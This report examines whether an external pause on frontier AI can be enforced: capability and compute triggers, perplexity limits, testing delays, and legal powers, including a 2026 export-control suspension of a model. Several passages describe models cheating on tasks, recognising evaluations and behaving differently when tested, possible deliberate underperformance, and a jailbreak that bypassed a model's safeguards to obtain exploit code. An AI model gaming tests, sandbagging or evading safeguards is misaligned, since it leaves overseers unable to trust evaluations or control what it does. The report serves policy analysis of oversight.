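# Can an external pause on AI development be enforced once capability thresholds are crossed?

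## What is an external pause, and what does enforcing one require?

An external pause is a halt to the training or deployment of an AI model, ordered by a body other than its developer, such as a regulator, a court or a treaty authority. A voluntary pause is one that a developer imposes on itself and can lift on its own. Many proposals for governing advanced AI rely on external pauses tied to a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which the developer must stop or add safeguards. An example is a model being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Other proposals use a compute threshold, which is a stated amount of computation used in training, regardless of what the model can do. Computation is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

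An external pause differs from a voluntary one in who decides when it ends, though the two can look the same at first. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It continued smaller research runs, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and kept the choice of whether to extend the delay in January. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration in California proposed an external pause. State officials could order a halt to a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect before any court had reviewed it, and officials would lift it once the danger had passed. California doesn't have this power yet, and the legislature would have to create it, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns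 of dangerous AI models*.

People who reject a general pause sometimes accept a narrower external pause, such as government blocking a single model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay of 30 November 2026, but he also proposed in it that government be able to block models it judges unsafe, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

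### What there is to stop

Today's AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model gets something wrong. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model to answer a question or carry out a task, which is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the infrastructure around them, but training takes far more. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

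AI models are developed in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, the developer refines the model with specialised examples, human feedback or rewards for correct answers, using a moderate amount of compute. The developer can then deploy the model internally (use it within the company, including for research), release it to customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Research on methods continues throughout, and some of it produces algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability.

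An order that stops only one of these activities leaves the others running, and those now matter more than they once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A regulator who froze only pretraining would leave developers free to use the other two methods. If the regulator froze only public release, the company could keep using the model internally, where outsiders see least. And if the regulator stopped everything at one company, its rivals could still use the research it had already published.

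*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities, and adds controls on research. The powers an authority needs depend on when it acts. Limits on training may be enough before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, those limits come too late for it, and the authority has to control who runs it. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers planning for the earlier situation proposed halting the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Two of them told Nautilus that people could go on using existing models throughout the halt.

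### The steps from threshold to restart

Verification means using evidence to check whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement includes verification, but also stopping or punishing a breach. Enforcing a pause that begins at a capability threshold takes nine steps, most of which require someone who can inspect the developer's work.

| Step | What has to happen | Does it need sight of development? |
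|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A legislature, regulator or treaty body sets the level of capability at which the duty begins | Not to write it, but yes to set it sensibly |
| Measurement | Someone tests the model against that level | Yes |
| Report | The result reaches a body that can act on it | Yes |
| Decision | That body judges whether the model has crossed the threshold | Only through the evidence it receives |
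| Order | It issues a binding instruction that names what must stop | Legal power matters more, though the drafter must know what there is to name |
| Stop | The developer's staff shut down the runs and uses in question | Yes |
| Verification | Someone outside checks that the work has stopped and stays stopped | Yes, or else physical evidence from chips and data centres |
| Response to breach | An authority fines the developer, cuts off its compute or shuts the work down itself | Not once it knows of the breach |
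| Resumption | Someone decides, on stated grounds, that work may restart | Yes |

Suppose a country forbids further work on any model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help in more than a third of attempts. A company called Kestrel is three months into training a new model when outside evaluators find that it succeeds in four out of ten attempts. They tell the regulator the next day. Within a week, the regulator orders Kestrel to stop training the model, stop using it in-house and keep it off the market. Kestrel complies, and inspectors with access to its computing logs confirm this. If the inspectors find that Kestrel has restarted training, the regulator can fine it a fifth of its yearly revenue. Work resumes once the evaluators have tested a safer version.

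The pause could have failed at any of these links. If the statute had set the threshold at "serious offensive capability" without a success rate, Kestrel's lawyers could have argued about the meaning until the training run was over. If evaluators had tested the model without the software tools that Kestrel's own staff give it, they might have seen one success in ten, too few to report. If the reporting duty had covered only products on sale, Kestrel would not have had to disclose the result. A regulator with nobody able to interpret the result would have had to wait for a second opinion, and one without clear statutory power would have lost in court. Under an order that covered only pretraining, Kestrel could have fine-tuned its existing model and used it to write code for the next one. If the only proof of compliance had been a signed letter, the regulator would never have learned of a restarted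 run, and if the fine had been small, Kestrel could have paid it and carried on. If Kestrel had judged for itself when the model was safe enough, the pause would have been voluntary by the time it ended.

Some of these failures are public, such as a court striking down an order, but others go unnoticed. When a test underrates a model, outsiders see the same result they would see for a safe model. The unnoticed failures occur mostly in the steps that require visibility into development, so a government that improves only its legal powers may not know how often it should have used them.

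Enforcement can also fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the nine steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Making any one step perfect raises that only to 43 per cent, while bringing all nine up to 99 per cent raises it to about 91 per cent. Real steps are not independent. A company that hides a test result will probably hide a restarted run too, while one good evaluator with lasting access could serve measurement, reporting, verification and resumption. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that spreading effort over the weak steps is more effective than perfecting a single step.

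In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology was for each part of a pause. They found no technical hurdle to mandatory reporting of capabilities, outside evaluation of models or protected channels for whistleblowers. They judged that defining capability thresholds and placing auditors inside companies would take significant effort. AI systems that audit AI development and controls built into chips did not yet have working prototypes. They call the grades preliminary, and a high grade means only that technology is not the obstacle. Mandatory reporting, for example, would still need legislation. Still, by their grades, the parts of a pause that depend on people with access are closer to ready than the technology that might replace those people.

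### From an open letter to if-then commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought the idea to a wide public and had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. During it, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

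The letter gives little of the detail that the nine steps require. The signatories defined the trigger by comparison with one named model but gave no test for "more powerful". They set a fixed minimum length that did not depend on progress on the protocols. Only one sentence mentions an external pause, as a fallback in which governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. An open letter does not need the detail of a statute, and the institute published policy recommendations separately. But governments did not impose a moratorium, and more than three years later Nautilus reported that Washington and Beijing had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

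In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, replaced the calendar with a test. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

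They suggest that the threshold for ending the pause might be higher than the one that triggered it, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

They also proposed that the developer halt training and fine-tuning, hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already available and stop publishing related research. They were less sure about stopping the research itself. That uncertainty matters because they warned elsewhere that if developers keep improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could leap as soon as it ends.

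Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply. Under voluntary pausing, developers face only public pressure, helped by whistleblowers, and each company decides for itself when to resume. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract, monitor one another and face penalties for a breach. A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty, and an agreement among competitors to stop work may itself breach antitrust law. With a mutual auditor, one outside organisation tests every participant's models, tells the others when one fails and decides when work may restart. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came close to the best balance between what society would want and what companies would accept. Under required pausing, the law obliges developers to pause, and a regulator investigates, issues fines and decides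 when work may resume, with the auditor's advice.

Only a pause required by law is an external pause in the full sense. The mutual auditor has real authority, but only as long as the developer honours the contract. Alaga and Schuett expected a legal requirement to produce the highest compliance and wanted developers to face one eventually, but they worried that legislation would be slow and that regulators might have reasons not to enforce it. They acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they claimed. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but they left open what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

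A year later, in September 2024, Holden Karnofsky recast the idea as an "if-then commitment" in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In this version, a developer pauses only if the safeguards are not ready when the model reaches the capability.

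In Karnofsky's worked example, the tripwire is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model reaches that point may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who can do neither should not even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing as the warning signs appear. This kind of commitment has political appeal because people can sign it whether they expect such a model next year or never. But to regulate this way, somebody must judge the developer's safeguards as well as the model's capability.

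In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and he hoped regulators could begin turning tested practices into rules in about two years. He also accepted that early commitments might include an escape clause, which lets a company drop its promise when a rival that has made none is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be reasonable in a voluntary policy, but in an external pause it would let the developer decide whether to resume.

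Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks typically name capabilities that would trigger safeguards or a pause, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the thresholds remain largely qualitative. One developer, Magic, promises to halt further development if its models pass set benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. This is about as concrete as these promises get, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still calls for an explicit threshold for pausing once a danger has appeared and an account of what would count as having contained it.

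## What can trigger a pause, and can the trigger be measured in time?

A regulator can enforce a threshold only if someone measures the relevant quantity while there is still time to act. Proposals use four kinds of trigger: tests of what a model can do, the compute used to train it, the share of AI research done by AI systems, and perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The developer usually learns the result first in all four cases. The triggers differ in how early the measurement is available and how closely it tracks the danger.

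| Trigger | Who holds the data | When the figure exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and whoever runs its data centre | Before training, from the plan | Better methods lower the compute that a dangerous model needs |
| Perplexity | The developer | During training, at any saved version of the model | Gains from post-training don't show up in it |
| Capability tests | The developer and any outside evaluator with access | After some or all of the training | A poor result may reflect a poor test |
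| Automated share of research | The developer | After the research has taken place | Nobody has agreed what to count |

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a developer has to reserve its chips before a large run begins. If a company plans to use 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could refuse permission before the model exists. The owner of the data centre can make the same estimate, which gives the regulator a second source. This is partly why treaty proposals often rely on compute caps.

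Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute cap. According to estimates Barnett cites, it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year at the slow end of that range, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. If the regulator left the cap unchanged for two years, a developer could stay under it and still build a model that would have needed 9 to 3,600 times the permitted compute when the cap was set. The regulator could lower the cap every few months, but the range is so wide that nobody could say by how much. Each cut would also bring more ordinary models under the rule.

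Developers could also work around a cap by splitting one training run across several small clusters, or by using more compute for inference, which a limit on training doesn't count. Barnett treats the second route as more speculative and points out that dangerous amounts of inference might still need large clusters that inspectors already watch. A compute threshold can also fail without anyone cheating, because the field gets better at training models.

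### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Inverting these gives 2, 4 and 8, which multiply to 64. Because there are three tokens, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. It would also be 4 if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, as Raschka explains in a guide to the measure. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, which is about 1.39 in this example.

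OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining only. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in written steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models showed what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more such capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

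The figures are close together. If they are natural logarithms, the GPT-3.5 base model gave the correct next token an average probability of 37 per cent (geometric mean), the model that produced the mathematics gave it 47 per cent, and Pachocki's next window begins at about 50 per cent. Anyone setting a limit on this scale would have to measure precisely, because an error of two or three percentage points could be as large as the gap between one generation of capabilities and the next.

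The developer can calculate perplexity from any saved version of a model during pretraining, so a limit on it could stop a run partway through, before anyone has turned the base model into a useful product. The regulator also wouldn't have to list every danger in advance, which helps because, as Pachocki admits, it was not clear beforehand that these capabilities would appear at these scores. But this also makes a limit hard to justify, because nobody can say which danger would appear past 0.70.

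Pachocki himself lists four difficulties with the measure. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out advances outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare, though he believes that transferable comparisons are possible if companies commit to transparency. Finally, text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, so the score has a lower limit, and nobody knows what it is. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

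The unknown floor affects where to place successive limits. A model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have closed 38 per cent of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it were 0.30. A regulator who spaced limits evenly along the scale might therefore permit much bigger jumps in ability at each one.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare partly because the companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens and its model averages a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another company's cuts it into 20 tokens and its model averages 1.0. Both models have a total loss of 20 on the passage, so they predict it equally well, yet their scores differ by about as much as those of GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematics model. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes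 removes this difference. The result, converted to base 2, is called bits per byte. Raschka says the test text and the amount of earlier text the model may consult must also match, and bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in either.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible when a rival cooperates. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes his statement and reports several doubts about the published curve. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement.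 thezvi thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

Post-training is the larger gap. thezvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the published scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models during that time. If regulators in 2023 had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have released most of those models without crossing it.

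A limit on perplexity would also give companies, which now compete for low scores, a reason to make their models look worse on the official text. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A developer subject to that test could train on less code and more of everything else, stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference in post-training. An evaluator could make this harder by choosing the test text and keeping it secret, but would need access to the base model, which outsiders almost never have.

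Even so, an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each unit of compute. A more efficient training method lets developers train a more capable model without exceeding a compute cap, but the gain still appears as lower perplexity.

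### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI turned it into a proposal for the whole industry. Anews reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote the proposal together. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Its second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. For the first threshold, it wants readiness to be judged by monitorability (how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why), because more capable models have proved harder to monitor.

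This is an if-then commitment triggered by a number, but nobody has set the number. Pachocki had asked for a first limit and for a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither the limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal of 30 November didn't supply any of these details. Altman described it that day as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced.

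The same day, Amodei proposed a power to block models. It would also rely on capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on computing power. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and regulators would act when a model passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He gave no values either, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. thezvi had already complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative metric.

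Two of the leading developers now accept that crossing a threshold should be able to force them to stop, but neither has said where that threshold lies. OpenAI proposes a shared standard among developers and leaves open who would apply it, whereas the agency Amodei proposes could impose an external pause. That agency would still have to choose the threshold, and the companies hold most of the information it would need.

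### The automated share of AI research

A third option is to trigger a pause when AI systems do more than a set share of the work of building AI. Barnett argues for restraining such models because a model that can't itself cause a catastrophe may still help to build one that can. A set share also seems simple to write into law, for example as a limit of half.

Whether AI does half of the work depends on what is counted. Suppose that researchers at Kestrel, the fictional developer from the hospital-network example, complete 100 pieces of work a month, and an AI system adds 300 small experiments, each chosen by a person. The automated share is 75 per cent if we count tasks, but zero if we count decisions about what to try next. Now suppose that the system instead contributes a single idea that halves the cost of pretraining, and people do everything else. The automated share of tasks is then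 about 1 per cent, although this case should worry a regulator far more.

Pachocki makes a similar objection to the usual measures of automation. He argues that they track AI taking over all the stages of development, so they miss the jump that could come from AI doing only pretraining algorithm research well. He thinks a burst of fundamental advances in that research is conceivable as soon as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's faster progress on perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A rule based on the share of tasks automated might have registered little of that progress.

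The data also arrive late and are easy to present favourably. Only the company knows who did what, and it finds out after the work is over. It can ask an employee to approve each step and call the process human-led. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes, among its five principles for legislation, a speed limit that does not depend on a percentage and is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. The period would start when the model exists, so the regulator would not have to count tasks. It would still have to define "much more capable", which again requires capability tests, and check that any work done under the exception is safety work.

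### Why a test can rarely show that a capability is absent

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator cares about. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal experiment for biological weapons. Researchers would give determined people without expertise basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to produce a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators run approximations. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the pathogen. They can also have human experts play the part of a future AI over chat to learn at which steps advice helps most, then write quick tests from the transcripts. When Karnofsky was writing in 2024, evaluators most often asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

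Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert adviser, provided that the evaluators got the best out of it. That condition is the main difficulty, because a model that failed may succeed with different prompts, further fine-tuning or better tools. A success usually shows that the model has the ability being tested. The main exceptions are models that memorised the answer from their training data and models that cheated.

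Chance makes the asymmetry worse. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100. If evaluators run 50 independent attempts, all 50 will fail with a probability of 61 per cent, and the model will look safe. A user who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running more attempts, but a serious test of a long task may take days and be expensive. The result also covers only the prompts and tools they thought of.

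Cheating also makes positive results harder to interpret. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR said its June figures were not robust. Under a law with a 40-hour threshold, the model would have been legal under one scoring rule and illegal under the other two. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of the choice of scoring rule. If task length doubles every four months, that gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress. A statute that names a test would therefore need to specify the scoring rule too.

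Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported with OpenAI in 2025 that this evaluation awareness was rising. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being evaluated can pass a test of conduct and then act differently in real use. In principle it could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, although evaluators can counter this to some extent by training it on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase further as models reach the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and he expects today's main methods of checking alignment (whether a model's aims match its developers' aims) to become less reliable. If he is right, passing a test will be the weakest evidence about those models, which are the ones regulators most need to judge.

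Companies can also shape the results. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined developer would find hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which he says wrote one safety framework for a California law and keeps a separate one that it treats as the real policy. Without falsifying anything, a company that wants to pass can assign a junior team to the testing, give the model few tools and stop once the result looks reassuring.

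Tests also go out of date. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Once every new model gets full marks, the test no longer distinguishes a dangerous one, and writing a replacement takes time.

### How far capability can grow between a test and an order

Suppose that evaluators test a developer's models every six months. In January, its best model falls just short of the threshold. In July, its best model exceeds the threshold, and the regulator takes another 90 days to review the evidence, hear the company and issue an order. If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, capability would grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between the January and July tests, and by a factor of 2^2.25, or about 4.8, between the January test and the order.

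| Time since the last test below the threshold | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (monthly tests, 30-day decision) | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months (six-monthly tests, 90-day decision) | 8.0 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |

The result gives a rough size for the safety margin, the distance between the level at which the duty to stop begins and the level that people fear. If a regulator believed that models became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and tests and decisions took nine months in all, it would have to set the trigger at about 8.4 hours, which is below METR's lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol. With monthly tests and a decision within 30 days, the trigger could rise to about 28 hours. Besides catching cheats, evaluators who work inside a company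 and can test each new version when it appears would therefore let the regulator leave more harmless models alone.

Measurement error also uses up the margin. METR's middle reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is 6.3 times its lowest. A cautious regulator who used the lowest kind of reading, and feared it was too low by that factor, would have to lower the trigger further, from 8.4 hours to about 80 minutes. Few people would support a pause at that level, so past a certain point better tests are more useful than a wider margin.

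A temporary order would help in a different way, by making the developer stop as soon as it received the test result. The regulator would decide afterwards whether to make the stop permanent, so the 90 days would add little delay at that company. California's proposed emergency power would work this way. Amodei's waiting period is weaker, since the company could keep using the new model for its customers while the agency studied it.

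All these figures assume an average rate of progress, but progress is uneven. A developer may have no new model for five months and then finish one that is several times more capable than the last. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's mathematical results began when the company moved to a new base model, and then came one after another. One such jump could use up a margin that covers nine months of average growth. Testing partly trained models offers some protection, because it can reveal a jump during training.

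Task length is also only a proxy for danger. Moving a large program from one language to another may take a long time and be harmless, while a short task may supply the missing step in building a weapon. METR's horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half of the time, but someone attacking a computer network can tolerate many failures, and someone relying on a model to run a power station can tolerate almost none. Doubling the task length doesn't imply doubling the harm. The calculation is useful for thinking about delay, but it can't show where the dangerous level is. A regulator concerned with biology or cyberattack would need growth rates from tests in those fields.

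### Early triggers and late ones

An early trigger stops models that would have done no harm. Suppose that, for every dangerous model it catches, it also halts nine harmless ones for three months each. Customers wait longer for those products, and some useful research is delayed. The companies lose money and have reason to lobby against the rule, and after several false alarms the public may side with them. Amodei objects to a general halt in AI development partly because people would forgo its benefits. A rule that halted most new models would deprive people of much the same benefits.

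A late trigger delays fewer harmless models but risks acting after a dangerous one exists, which is harder to undo than a delay. Barnett argues that it is prohibitively difficult to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model, and that governments may be unable to tell when they have passed the last point at which restraint would work. He therefore recommends a conservative approach. On the figures above, an early trigger is justified if stopping one dangerous model in time matters more than avoiding nine three-month delays. That is easy to argue for a model that could help kill large numbers of people. It is harder to argue when the threshold is for something vaguer, such as general intelligence, because nobody knows whether the true ratio is nine to one or 900 to one.

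Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have put this ban into a bill. Even under an outright ban, someone would have to decide which models are too powerful, preferably before training ends, and would face the same trade-off between stopping too much and stopping too late.

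The most workable answer is to attach different duties to different thresholds. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is fairly near. A regulator could also use early, easily collected measurements to decide when closer testing is needed. A planned run above a set compute level, or a sharp fall in perplexity partway through training, would oblige the developer to admit evaluators and test the model at once. Those tests would determine whether the developer had to stop. A false alarm at the early stage would mean a few weeks of testing, so the regulator could set the early thresholds low. The later, more expensive trigger could be set closer to the dangerous capability, because evaluators would already be in place and the delay would be shorter.

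Such a scheme still needs a rule for uncertain results, which will be common. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, every weakness in the tests favours the developer, and a model that hides its abilities counts as safe. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, an honest company with a harmless model may wait months for evidence that nobody knows how to produce. OpenAI's second principle puts the burden on the developer, at least on paper. Because a test that doesn't find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, putting the burden on the developer is the better default for the few capabilities that could cause mass deaths, but it is too strict for most others.

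## Who has the legal power to order a pause?

As of December 2026, no authority in the United States or the European Union has a clear statutory power to make a company stop training a model. The European Commission can order a developer to take a general-purpose model off the European market. California can fine developers that fail to publish or report what its law requires, and New York will soon be able to do the same. The US Department of Commerce has gone furthest in practice. In June 2026, it used export-control law to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

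| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What the authority can stop | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Supply of a model on the EU market | No fixed deadline, and talks may come first | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US export controls | Department of Commerce | A national-security concern | Exports, which Commerce took to include foreign nationals' use of a model | At once | For a wilful violation, up to 20 years in prison and $1 million |
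| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Failure to publish or report | Nothing | – | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Failure to publish or report | Nothing | – | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of the report and, in a letter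 Anthropic received on 12 June, ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. It had finished by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

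The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that the bypass could help someone produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back, but outsiders could repeat them on the publicly available models.

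To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to service the next day.

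This was a real external pause, but only of deployment. A government imposed it against the developer's wishes and decided when it ended. The order covered only foreign nationals, and the worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying. Anthropic could have kept training its next model throughout, and its American staff could have kept using Fable. Most proposals would trigger a pause at a capability threshold set in advance, but officials had set none and acted on a report that a safeguard had failed.

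### Why export law is a poor basis for a pause

The Commerce Department could act within hours because it can send an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can use such a letter to tell a company privately that a certain activity now needs a licence, and it has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. It doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the Fable order and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

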